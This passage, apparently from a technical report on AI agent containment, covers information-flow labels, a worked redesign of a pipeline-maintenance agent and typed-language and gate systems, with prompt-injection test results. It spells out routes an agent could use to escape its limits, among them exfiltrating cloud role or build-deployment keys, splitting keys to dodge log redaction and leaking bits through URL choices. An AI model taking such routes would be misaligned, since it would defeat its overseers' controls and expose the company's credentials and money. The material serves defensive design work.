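Keeping data out of the model's context is safer. If the surrounding software stores a secret in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, the model can pass the name to a tool without reading the secret, and the model's label stays low.

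### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues have proved that the cautious rule works even when the model writes code and the system runs it. Their proof is for LLMbda, a small programming language with commands for sending text to a model and receiving its reply. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation, whose label rises to cover every message the program sends. When a reply contains code, the code runs with the conversation's label on its program counter, so nothing it computes can have a lower label.

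LLMbda also blocks the branch leak. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that *x* is false, sends a correction only if a secret is true, and then asks for *x*. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the correction, because a decision based on a secret may not change a public conversation. Raising the conversation's label at that point would not be enough, because the conversation would still be public whenever the secret was false.

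A program can also fork a conversation into a temporary copy and discard the copy afterwards. An agent can read an untrusted email in the fork and bring back a single labelled answer. The main conversation keeps its old label unless the program adds that answer to it.

The main theorem is a version of noninterference for random programs, which are relevant here because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. The theorem applies to any two starting states that differ only in data the observer isn't allowed to see. If the program always finishes, the observer has exactly the same probability of seeing each result from either state. If it sometimes fails to finish, the probabilities can differ, but the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average of the two chances of not finishing. For example, if a program fails to finish 2% of the time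 with one key and 4% with another, the distance is at most 3%.

A program stops when it violates a policy, so a block counts as the program not finishing and may still leak information. CaMeL's retry loop could repeat this leak. Garby and colleagues put their own agent's retry loop inside the language. The agent first practises on an artificial version of its tools and starts the real task only when its program works, so errors caused by real data never influence the program.

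The theorem covers every program in the language and doesn't assume that the model is honest or competent. Garby and colleagues checked the proof by computer, and the program they reasoned about is the one that runs the agent. But the guarantee still depends on several things outside it:

- The developer has labelled every source of data correctly and put a check on every sensitive operation.
- The model's reply depends only on the conversation the program sends. If the model service remembered a user's earlier conversations, discarding a fork would not erase what the model had read in it.
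- The data sources are all part of the program. Garby and colleagues list this as a limitation, because real tools interact with services outside it.
- The observer sees only the program's results, and not, for instance, how long it took.

The theorem also covers only information, so the joint procedure still has to add the permission to start machines wherever the string that grants it can go.

### Lowering a label on purpose

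Declassification deliberately lowers a confidentiality label, and endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, marking untrusted data as trusted. Without them, an agent could never publish anything after reading a secret, or act on an email it had read.

Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming email and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The category comes from an untrusted email, so the mail tool would reject it. To get around this, the program maps the category to a tag from a fixed list and endorses the tag. With eight tags, whoever wrote the email can control at most three bits of the subject line and can't insert their own text.

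They prove that endorsement in LLMbda cannot weaken the protection of secrets, no matter what an attacker writes or how often the program endorses it, but endorsement does weaken integrity. In tests on a simulated bank account, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent endorsed that request. With endorsement turned off, the agent blocked the attack but could no longer do the task.

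Each exception needs its own justification because the analysis stops following the data at that point. The reasons for endorsing an email's category don't justify endorsing a bank account number from the same email. Revealing whether a single PIN guess is correct reveals little, but someone who can keep guessing will find a four-digit PIN within 10,000 attempts. The justification should therefore cover what the exception releases, how many times, and who can trigger it.

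Garby and colleagues object to automatic exceptions for this reason. FIDES, another defence for agents, has an optional rule that lets through values with few possibilities, such as yes-or-no answers. A reviewer who sees that the system let a value through can't tell whether it was harmless or part of a leak.

For a cloud key, the usual exception is a trusted component that adds the key to the agent's requests and returns the replies without the key's label. Dropping the label is justified only if the replies can't contain the key. If the agent could choose the destination, it could send a request to a server that repeats whatever it receives and read the key in the reply. The component therefore has to fix the destination, and the analyst has to check that the service's error messages don't contain the key.

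A language model can also decide what to release, but that is much harder to justify. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every attempt by an agent to write or share something. Ordinary code tracks the labels, and a separate model, which never sees the agent's conversation, compares the proposed text with the protected records. The system reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5% in one type of attack, and to between 0% and 3.3% across all the tests. Those tests assumed a trustworthy agent and excluded prompt injection, whereas a reachability check assumes an agent that would try to disguise a key from the second model. The check would have to keep the secret label on any text that this model approved, or list the model among its trusted components.

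## A worked example: checking and redesigning a maintenance agent

A company uses an AI agent to maintain its data pipeline, the programs that collect sales records each night and load them into a database. The company, the agent and the prices are invented for illustration, but the permissions work as they do on Amazon's cloud and on GitHub, where the company keeps its code in a private repository. The agent has five tools:

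- `read_repo` reads any file in the repository.
- `run_tests` runs shell commands in a container that has a copy of the repository and an internet connection.
- `open_pr` pushes a new branch to the repository and opens a pull request, which proposes the change for a person to review.
- `fetch_page` downloads a web page from any address.
- `resize_cluster` changes the group of cloud machines that process the data. It passes the model's settings to the cloud unchanged, including the number of machines, the script they run on starting and the role they run under.

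The last tool uses a cloud role that can create machines and assign roles to them. The other four run on a machine with no cloud role.

The company also has a build system, which runs the tests in every pull request. It holds a deployment key that can install software on the company's production servers and create new servers. The build system isn't one of the agent's tools, and whoever set up the agent may never have thought about it.

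### The list and the graph

The agent's job requires up to four cluster machines, which cost $3 an hour each, and documentation from twelve websites. Four machines running all day cost 4 × $3 × 24 = $288, so the engineer writes this list:

| Target resource | What the agent must not be able to do |
|---|---|
| Compute | Run more than four machines at once in the company's cloud account |
| Money | Run up more than $288 a day in machine charges, or make any payment |
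| Credentials | Read a key or password, or let an outsider read one |
| Network spread | Connect to any host except the twelve, or run unreviewed code outside the test container |

Renting machines elsewhere or earning money would require a connection to an outside service, so the last entry covers both.

The graph has these edges, leaving out the results that each tool returns to the model:

```
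model --call--> read_repo
model --call--> run_tests ------write--> internet
model --call--> fetch_page -----write--> internet
model --call--> open_pr --------write--> repository
model --call--> resize_cluster --holds--> cloud role

cloud role --------create--> new machines --holds--> other roles

repository --------read----> read_repo, run_tests, build machine
deployment key ----read----> build machine
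build machine -----write---> internet
```

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network its environment has, so the container determines the edges from `run_tests`, not the tool's source code.

### What the documentation confirms

Two of the most important edges depend on how Amazon and GitHub behave, so the engineer has to look them up.

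According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, anyone who can assign a role to a service can use that role's permissions through the service. In its example, Alice can't access the company's storage herself, but if she can assign a service a role with access, the service can use the storage on her behalf. Programs on a cloud machine can also read temporary credentials for the machine's role. The model can therefore create a machine, assign it a powerful role and have the start-up script send the role's credentials to an outside server.

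Each role has its own policy stating which services may use it, so the graph needs edges only to the roles that cloud machines may use, not to every role in the account. The engineer can't find out whether anyone has assigned a role this way before by searching the logs for the permission's name, because assigning a role produces no log entry of its own. The evidence is in the entry for the machine that received the role.

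On GitHub, a build's access to secrets depends on where the pull request comes from. GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains that the ordinary pull-request trigger gives no secrets to a request from a fork, which is a separate copy of the repository. This protection doesn't cover a request from a branch inside the repository, which is the kind of branch `open_pr` creates. GitHub's *Secure use reference* says that anyone who can write to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. So when the company let the agent push a branch, it also gave it access to the deployment key.

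GitHub removes secrets from build logs but warns that this is not a security boundary. A script can print the first four characters of a key and then the rest, and neither piece will match the text GitHub is looking for.

### The first verdict

The engineer runs the joint procedure, which alternates between spreading permissions and spreading secrets. In the first round, the model can create machines and get their roles, and code in a pull request can read the deployment key. In the second round, the key lets that code run on the production servers, where it can read the database password. The third round adds no new access because the database holds no more keys.

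| Resource | Verdict | A path that causes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fail | model → `resize_cluster` → cloud role → any number of machines |
| Money | Fail | The same path; 100 machines would cost $7,200 a day |
| Credentials | Fail | model → `open_pr` → repository → build machine, which can read the deployment key |
| Network spread | Fail | model → `run_tests` → internet |

A careful review of the five tools would probably find every path in this table except the one to the deployment key. That path is easy to miss because `open_pr` only writes text to a repository, and a person reviews the text before it becomes part of the product. The build system, however, runs the tests before that review. If the model adds a line to a test that sends the build machine's environment variables to an outside server, the key could leak within minutes of the pull request opening, and rejecting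 the request later wouldn't undo the leak.

### Redesigning in steps

The engineer starts with the cluster. An administrator fixes the machine type, start-up script and role in advance, and a small wrapper lets the model choose only the number of machines:

```
def resize(n):
    if type(n) is not int or not 0 <= n <= 4:
        return "refused"
    cluster.set_size(n)
    return "ok"
```

The wrapper sets the total number of machines instead of adding to it, so two simultaneous calls can't combine to exceed four. The spending limit also assumes that the cloud charges only for the time machines run. If it charged for at least an hour for every machine started, an agent that replaced all four every ten minutes could spend $1,728 a day, and the wrapper would have to limit restarts too.

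The wrapper's own role must also lose permission to assign roles. This shouldn't stop it from working, since most services need a role assigned only once, during set-up. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a command the engineer can use to check that the new policy does not grant specified permissions. These checks use automated reasoning, which AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes as backed by mathematical proof. The engineer still has to specify the right permissions. These should include the calls that attach or replace a role, since AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* covers existing machines as well as new ones. The checks also do not cover the wrapper's code, which needs its own proof.

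When the engineer runs the procedure again, the agent still fails the checks for compute and money. The path now goes through the build machine to the deployment key, which the agent can use to create servers without the wrapper.

The next step is therefore to withhold secrets from unreviewed pull requests. The engineer gives the agent its own fork, removes its write access to the main repository, and moves the deployment key into a GitHub environment. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, if an environment requires approval, a job can't read the environment's secrets until a designated reviewer approves the job. The build system can still deploy the pipeline, but only after someone approves the deployment.

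A different build trigger, `pull_request_target`, could undo this because it gives the build access to secrets even when the request comes from a fork. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* says this is safe by default because the build uses the main repository's code, but developers often change the settings to download and test the fork's code instead. The fork's code then runs with access to the secrets. GitHub plans to block this trigger by default from 2 December 2026, but only in public repositories, so this company has to search its build settings for it.

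Now that the agent can't reach the key, it passes the checks for compute, money and credentials. It still fails the check for network spread, so the engineer adds a wrapper to `fetch_page` that allows requests only to twelve hosts, matched by exact name. If an entry such as `azure.com` also matched every address ending in those letters, the agent could connect to servers run by Microsoft's customers.

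The wrapper also has to check where each request ends up. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a trusted site may redirect a visitor to another site. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that blocks the request types normally used for uploading, but the agent could still put a secret in the address of a page it requests, as in the programming agent's leak.

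Some fetch tools restrict whole addresses. OpenAI's system automatically fetches only addresses that a separate web index has already found in public. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* accepts only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results. Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation that a risk remains, partly because the choice of address can carry information. If an attacker's site had 1,024 public pages, each request would reveal ten bits, and 26 requests would be enough to leak a 256-bit key. The twelve-host limit prevents requests to the attacker's site, but the owners of the approved sites could still receive data this way.

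Next, the engineer takes the test container off the network. Docker's *None network driver* describes a setting that leaves a container with only a loopback device, which connects it to itself. The tests still need software libraries from the internet, so a set-up phase has to install them first. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar arrangement for the cloud version of Codex, a programming agent. Its set-up phase can use the network and any configured secrets. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent is offline by default. In this company, the set-up phase must use the list of libraries from the reviewed code. Otherwise the agent could add a library whose installation script runs while the network is still on.

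None of the agent's tools can now connect to an unapproved host, but the design fails the network spread check again. A pull request from the fork gets no secrets, but its tests run on a build machine with internet access. The agent could put a program in a test and have the build system run it there.

The last repair is to stop the build system from running code from a pull request until a person approves it. GitHub already does this by default for its own programming agent, Copilot, but in March 2026 it began letting administrators turn the approval off. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (GitHub, 2026) explains the change by saying that waiting for approval slows down feedback on whether the tests pass. GitHub's documentation warns that without approval, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or read its secrets. Changing this setting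 can therefore add or remove an edge in the graph without any change to the agent's code.

| Design | Compute | Money | Credentials | Network spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| After capping the cluster | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| After withholding build secrets | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| After limiting `fetch_page` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| After taking tests offline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
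| After holding builds for approval | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

### How precision changes the verdict

These verdicts use everything the engineer knows about the design. A cruder check would have given different answers for the redesigned agent. There are three settings to compare:

- **Graph only.** Any component may use all its permissions and pass on everything it receives.
- **Graph and proved wrappers.** The check also uses what the engineer has established about the cluster wrapper, the fetch wrapper and the approval steps.
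- **Both, plus data labels.** The check also tracks which files and messages could contain a key.

| Design | Setting | Compute | Money | Credentials | Network spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Graph only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Original | Graph and proved wrappers | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Original | Both, plus data labels | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Redesigned | Graph only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
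| Redesigned | Graph and proved wrappers | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Redesigned | Both, plus data labels | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Every failure of the original design is a path the agent could actually take, so removing it requires a redesign rather than better analysis. But a check that uses only the graph gives both designs the same verdict, as it did for the purse and the bare account.

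The failures of the redesigned agent are false alarms, provided that the assumptions below hold:

| Flag | Why it is a false alarm | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| More than four machines, or more than $288 a day | The wrapper refuses larger numbers | A proof of the wrapper, or the same cap in the cloud's own settings |
| Deployment key through the build machine | No job gets the key before approval | Including the approval step in the analysis |
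| Connection to an unapproved host | The fetch wrapper rejects the address, and unreviewed builds don't run | A proof of the fetch wrapper, including redirects, and including the approval step |
| Key in the repository sent to an approved host | The repository contains no keys | Data labels, after a search of the repository |

The proofs don't rule out the last of these, because the model can read a file and put its contents in a web address. Settling it requires knowing what the files contain. The search for keys has to include the repository's history, since a deleted password is still in the old versions.

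The model can also send source code to the approved hosts, but the design passes because source code isn't on the company's list. If the company added it, the design would fail the check at all three settings. A scheduled job could then download the documentation every night and let `fetch_page` read the local copy, so that no request from the model left the company.

### What the redesign cost

The agent can still read the code, run most tests, propose changes and adjust the cluster. But it can use only four machines, so a backlog that needs eight to finish in a night could take twice as long unless a person steps in. It also can't choose a machine with more memory for an unusually large job.

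Tests that contact a live service no longer work in the container, so the agent finds out whether they pass only after somebody approves the build. A fix that needs a new library has to wait for a person to approve the library. If the explanation of an error message is on a website that isn't on the allowed list, the agent can't read it. OpenAI observes that strict lists of sites cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without thinking. An engineer who gets daily requests to add sites may soon stop checking what each site does.

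GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains that on the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories. A company with a private repository would have to pay for the Enterprise plan or protect its deployment key another way.

### What the final verdict assumes

The design passes only if all of these are true:

- Amazon, GitHub and the container software enforce their rules as documented.
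- The agent has no other route to the cluster's controls, and the prices and billing rules stay the same.
- Reviewers notice harmful code, including code hidden in tests, and the agent can't use an account that has permission to approve its own work.
- The test container holds no credentials and has no access to the software that controls containers, which could start another one with a network connection.
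- The repository and its history contain no keys.
- The twelve hosts only serve pages. If a request to one of them could start a job or create an account, the agent would have a new way to obtain resources.
- Nobody changes the settings or adds a tool without running the check again.

The assumption about reviewers is the weakest because it can't be proved. A tired reviewer may miss one bad line in a 2,000-line pull request, whereas an engineer can prove that a short wrapper never requests a fifth machine.

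## Languages and tool layers that keep an agent within its permissions

The maintenance agent passed its final check because the engineer assumed that the running system would have only the permissions in the graph. There are two main ways to make that true. The agent can write its actions as a program, and a compiler can reject any program that exceeds the agent's permissions before it runs. Or a gate between the model and its tools can check each call as the model makes it.

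A compiler can examine a whole program, including branches that may never run, and follow a secret from the line that reads it to the line that would send it. But it can't determine which file a program will open if the program computes the path as it runs. A gate has the exact path, but it usually can't determine whether the text in an outgoing request came from a secret file. Most practical designs combine the two methods.

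### Types that list what code can use

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT. Its agent writes short programs in Scala and has no separate tools for reading files or fetching pages. It sends each program to a server, which compiles it before running it. If the compiler rejects a program, the agent gets the error message and can try again. The programs can affect the outside world only through a small library that handles files, commands, network connections and printing.

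Every value in Scala has a type, such as text or a whole number, and the compiler checks the types in advance. An experimental feature called capture checking adds to each type a list of the capabilities that the value might use, known as its capture set. Suppose `f` is a capability to write to one particular file. This function takes a piece of text and writes it there:

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)
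```

The function's type is `String ->{f} Unit`. `String` is the input, `Unit` means the function returns nothing useful, and `{f}` is the capture set. The set is an over-approximation, so it would contain `f` even if the function wrote to the file only under certain conditions.

A function with an empty capture set is pure. It can calculate a result from its input, but it holds no capability, so it can't write to a file, open a connection or print.

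TACIT uses purity to protect secrets. The developer marks certain folders as classified, and a program that reads a file from one of them gets the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can't open the wrapper. It can only give the wrapper's `map` method a function to run on the contents, and `map` accepts only pure functions. The compiler accepts this program, which removes stray spaces from a key:

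```
val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
key.map(k => k.trim)
```

It rejects this one, a shortened version of a program from the researchers' tests:

```
val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
key.map(k => println(k))
```

The second function prints, which requires a capability, so its capture set isn't empty. An attacker can't use the first function's result either, because `map` puts it back in a wrapper.

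To leak the key less directly, a function could save it in a variable outside itself, but the compiler tracks changes to outside variables too. The function could also raise an error with the key in the message. The compiler doesn't prevent this, so TACIT catches errors as the program runs and can wrap them like any other secret.

The agent can still do useful work with secrets. It can send wrapped text to a separate model that the developer trusts, perhaps one on the company's own machine, and get a wrapped summary back. If the agent prints the summary, the user's terminal shows the text, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The trusted model must have no tools and keep no memory between requests. The developer has to check the memory requirement because the compiler can't.

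### Keeping a capability inside its block

TACIT grants access to ordinary files for one block of code at a time. The function `requestFileSystem` creates a capability to a folder, passes it to the block, and cancels it when the block ends. A program might try to keep the access by returning something that still contains the capability:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("report.txt").read()
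```

This block returns a function that would read the file later, after the access should have ended. The function's capture set includes `fs`, which exists only inside the block, so the type of a value outside the block can't include it. The compiler therefore rejects the program. It would accept a block that read the report and returned the text, since text holds no capabilities. The rule limits how long the program can use the folder, but the program can keep whatever it has already read.

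Some features of Scala would defeat these checks, such as reflection, which lets a program find and call parts of other objects by name. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids reflection and any type conversion that would stop the compiler from tracking a capability. Safe mode would also fix the weakness of the Python purse, because a Scala purse could keep the account in a private variable that the agent's code can't inspect.

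Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the core of capture checking. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs a proof of its own.

### Where TACIT's guarantee stops

The compiler can't examine other programs that the agent's code starts. TACIT can limit the agent to a list of commands, and the researchers recommend listing only safe ones, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt`, a build tool for Scala, runs code from the project's build files. An agent that can edit those files could use `sbt` to run anything, much as the maintenance agent could use the build system.

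Network connections have a similar gap. The agent's program calls `requestNetwork` with a list of hosts, and the library refuses connections to any others. But the function's published definition doesn't restrict which hosts the program may list. A developer who wants to prevent an agent from spreading over the network should hard-code the approved hosts in the library itself.

The guarantee also doesn't cover timing. A pure function could run longer if the first bit of a key is 1, and anyone who can time the program would learn that bit.

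### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of keys, a database and classified documents. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, they asked the agent for secrets outright or used a false pretext, such as an emergency password change. They ran all 131 trials with two models, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. The table shows the percentage of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

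| Model | Secrets wrapped | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |

Most of the leaks came from the 11 malicious requests. With plain text, MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 but in only 3 of the 120 injection trials. Sonnet revealed them in 2 of the 11 and in none of the injection trials. A test set with a larger share of malicious requests would therefore have shown a much bigger difference between the two columns.

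The guarantee itself comes from the type system, and the trials are mainly evidence that the implementation has no obvious bugs.

The agents could still do ordinary tasks when the secrets were wrapped. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with wrapped secrets and 83.3% with plain-text secrets, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. The researchers think Sonnet's lower score with plain text may be an artefact of their set-up, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

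The researchers also tested whether writing Scala makes agents perform worse. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. They attribute this to the clearer format of the results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without, a difference of five problems.

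A further test used four sets of tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. One injection in about 1,900 trials was scored as a success. The attacker had planted a recommendation for one hotel in the reviews of another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted any mention of the attacker's hotel as a success. This was a fault in the scoring, because the policy did not forbid the agent from showing public reviews to the user.

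The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence that TACIT can protect money. The definition of the adapted banking tool `sendMoney` doesn't require a capability, and the agent's instructions warn that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. So the compiler apparently did not stop a program from making a payment based on what it found in classified text. The attacks may have failed mainly because the agent never read the text that contained them.

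### Permissions set by the surrounding program

A TACIT agent sends its programs to a separate server. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put the model's code inside the developer's own program instead. Where the program needs a whole number, for example, the developer can write:

```
agent[Int]("count the overdue invoices")
```

When the program reaches this line, the model writes code to produce the number, and LACUNA compiles that code as if the developer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables and functions visible at that point, so its position in the program determines its permissions. If the call is inside a block with a capability to read files but none for network access, the model's code can read files but can't send them over the network. To give a sub-agent fewer permissions, the developer can put its call in a separate function and pass in only what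 it needs.

An analyser can find an agent's permissions by looking at what is in scope at each call, which makes the graph easier to build. The protection also depends on where the developer puts the call, because a call at the end of a long function may be able to use everything the function has opened.

LACUNA checks all of the model's code before running any of it. In one example, the code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code because of the second step, so the balance stays at 100. An ordinary Python agent would have changed the balance before it reached the mistake.

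LACUNA also makes the `Classified` wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function for `map` without seeing the secret. In LACUNA, that function can call a trusted local model, which reads the secret and then writes suitable code. The compiler still requires the new code to be pure.

The prompt-injection results were slightly worse than TACIT's. On the AgentDojo tasks, with the same two models, 8 injections succeeded in about 1,900 trials. Zhao and colleagues don't explain each one, but they point out that an attacker can still misuse a capability the task needs.

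LACUNA also reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek's V4 Flash model solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is a difference of about 55 tasks, though the paper describes the results as on par. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. In one of the four sets of tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of that model's code.

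TACIT's scores on the same benchmark went up, so typed code doesn't always make agents worse. The two tests used different models and shared only two sets of tasks. LACUNA's test also disabled the models' step-by-step reasoning and ran each task only once. A developer would have to measure the effect for their particular model and tasks.

### Permissions as types of action

*Language-Based Agent Control* describes ELBA, a similar system that uses the language Haskell. A Haskell function's type shows whether it can affect anything outside itself, and developers can define their own types of action that allow only certain effects.

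The paper's main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may only use entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The developer defines a type of action called `BibIO`, with three operations: searching DBLP, fetching an entry, and adding an entry to a file. The last operation accepts only a value of type `Trusted Bib`, which the agent can get only by fetching an entry from DBLP. If the agent writes a program that makes up an entry and saves it with Haskell's standard file function, the compiler rejects the program because it has the wrong type.

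In a test of 100 tasks, none of the 925 citations from the ELBA agent had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

Developers could use the same method to restrict an invoice-paying agent to a list of approved payees. The payment function would accept only payees of a special type, and only the approved list could produce values of that type.

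An ELBA agent can start sub-agents, which must follow the parent's policy or a stricter one. A program of type `BibIO` can't contain a sub-agent with unrestricted access to files, for the same reason that it can't contain the standard file function.

The paper also proves that if Haskell's types guarantee something about the effects of every program, the guarantee still holds when programs can call agents. The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code that queries the model, type-checks the reply and runs it if it passes. The reply may contain more agent calls, but ELBA limits how deeply they nest, and the proof works upwards from the deepest level. The proof makes no assumption about how the model behaves.

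Types aren't enough to enforce every policy. To stop secrets from leaking, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that checks the program as it runs. The library raises the program's label when the program reads sensitive or untrusted data, and blocks any write that the label forbids.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack. All four models they used resisted every standard injection even with no policy, so those attacks couldn't show whether the policies worked. The researchers therefore changed ELBA so that any sub-agent that received text containing an attack got the attacker's text as its only instructions. They ran 735 such trials for each model.

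| | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Without policies | 16% to 42% | 67% to 76% |
| With policies | 0% | 40% to 48% |

This is a better test of a reachability check than ordinary injections are, because it starts from a sub-agent that the attacker already controls. However, agents completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks with the policies than without them, depending on the model.

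### Permissions that end with the subtask

An agent often needs a permission for a few minutes and then keeps it for the rest of the session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a gate that takes such permissions back. Before the session, the developer or the surrounding system supplies a contract that lists the permissions available at the start, the ones the agent may ask for later, and the events that end them.

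In the paper's example, a programming agent has to add a timeout setting to two files:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test, and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks to read some notes about packaging. PORTICO refuses because the contract doesn't include them.
3. It asks for the second file, which the contract makes available on request. PORTICO issues temporary references, called handles, for reading and editing the file.
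4. The agent edits the file and the tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handles.
5. The agent tries to use an old handle, and PORTICO refuses.

The model can regain the permission only through a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval, not by requesting it again.

To test this, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same times but never revoked them. PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, while the other system allowed all ten. In a separate test of six forbidden writes, PORTICO blocked all six and the other system allowed them all. These results confirm that revocation works as intended, but a system without it would almost certainly fail these tests. They don't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

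In another comparison, the agent's interface offered actions that the gate would refuse. No forbidden action went through, but blocked attempts rose from 67 to 84. Hiding actions that the agent can't use may therefore prevent some wasted attempts, though the comparison covered only four episodes.

An adversarial agent could keep a permission by never finishing the subtask. In the example, it could leave a mistake in the code so that the tests never pass. The contract should therefore also end each permission after a fixed time.

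If calls can run at the same time, a call might pass the check just before PORTICO cancels the permission and take effect just afterwards. The tested version handles one request at a time, and Santos-Grueiro says a concurrent version would have to check the handle again immediately before the effect.

The joint procedure for spreading permissions and secrets treats every permission as permanent, so revoking one doesn't change its verdict. To account for revocation, an analyst can check each phase of the work separately, as long as each phase starts with everything the agent could have learned or changed in earlier phases. If the agent reads a cloud key in the first phase and gets network access in the second, it can still send the key, because PORTICO doesn't remove anything from the model's context. A machine the agent started will also keep running after the agent's permission to start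 machines has ended.

### Narrower permissions for sub-agents

When one agent delegates work to others, a single policy for the whole task gives each of them permissions that only some need. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) addresses this with CapScope, a layer in the software that runs a programming agent's tool calls.

In the example given for CapScope, a coordinating agent has to fix failing tests. It uses one sub-agent, the runner, to run the tests and another, the patcher, to edit the code. An attacker has changed a test so that it prints an official-looking message with instructions to replace a security key in the source code. The runner reads the message and may treat it as genuine, but CapScope has given it permission only to run tests, so it can't make the change.

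CapScope sets the permissions in three steps:

1. Before the agent reads any files, a separate call to a language model predicts which files and commands the task will need. This call includes only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the ceiling for the whole task.
2. When an agent delegates work, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. CapScope drops any that exceed the ceiling on what that agent may delegate.
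3. Before each tool call, CapScope checks the permissions of the agent that made it. It checks each part of a compound command separately, so an agent can't attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

The researchers call these permissions capabilities, but the permissions are entries in a table that the model can't access. The model still names files and commands as text.

The tests of CapScope used five repair tasks in Python, with injections in five places, such as a project's documentation or the output of its tests. Each combination was run three times, which gave 75 runs for CapScope and 75 for each of three alternatives with broader permissions. The injected action took place in 3 of the 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of the 75 with each alternative. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the alternatives completed 68 to 72 each.

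CapScope achieves this large reduction with little loss of useful work, but a reachability check can't count all of it, because the check assumes that all the untrusted agents cooperate. For example, if the runner passes the attacker's message to the coordinator, the coordinator can ask the patcher to make the change. The analyst should therefore treat every agent as having all the permissions under the task's ceiling. The ceiling doesn't exist until a user makes a request, so a check before deployment has to use the broadest ceiling that the validating code would accept.

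CapScope also isn't designed to keep data secret. Bouras and colleagues point out that search commands such as `grep` can read files outside the folders an agent may read, and that a test command such as `pytest` runs the project's own code. They recommend combining CapScope with a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections those programs can use.

### What each design needs and what it can limit

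| Design | What developers must supply | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | A Scala library (about 1,000 lines that projects can share, plus a few hundred for each set of tools) and a list of classified folders | Leaks of credentials in those folders; network hosts, if the library fixes the list |
| LACUNA | A Scala program with each agent call in a narrow scope | The same resources, with different permissions for each call |
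| ELBA | A Haskell program, types for the permitted actions, and labels for sensitive data | Leaks of labelled credentials; which tools the agent can use; the source of values such as payees |
| PORTICO | A contract for each task and a catalogue of what every tool call can affect | File changes, commands and network connections, for as long as a subtask lasts |
| CapScope | A way to block tool calls, a separate record for each agent, and code to validate the ceiling | File changes and the commands an agent can start |

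None of the five provides a ready-made limit on total spending or the number of machines. Zhao and colleagues say their type system can't limit resource use, and *Language-Based Agent Control* mentions more advanced type systems that could, but only as a possible extension. For now, the developer has to put a purse or a cluster wrapper in the trusted library and prove that it keeps to its limit. The language or gate can then ensure that the agent has no other way to reach the account.

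These layers also control only the actions that pass through them. Any of the five would still allow the maintenance agent to open a pull request, so the engineer would still need to keep the deployment key away from unreviewed builds.

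## How conservative the check can be before useful software fails it

Typed languages and gates vary widely in how much useful work they prevent. TACIT had little effect on how many tasks agents completed, while agents under ELBA's policies completed at least a third fewer. A check before deployment can also prevent useful work, because it flags some harmless designs along with dangerous ones.

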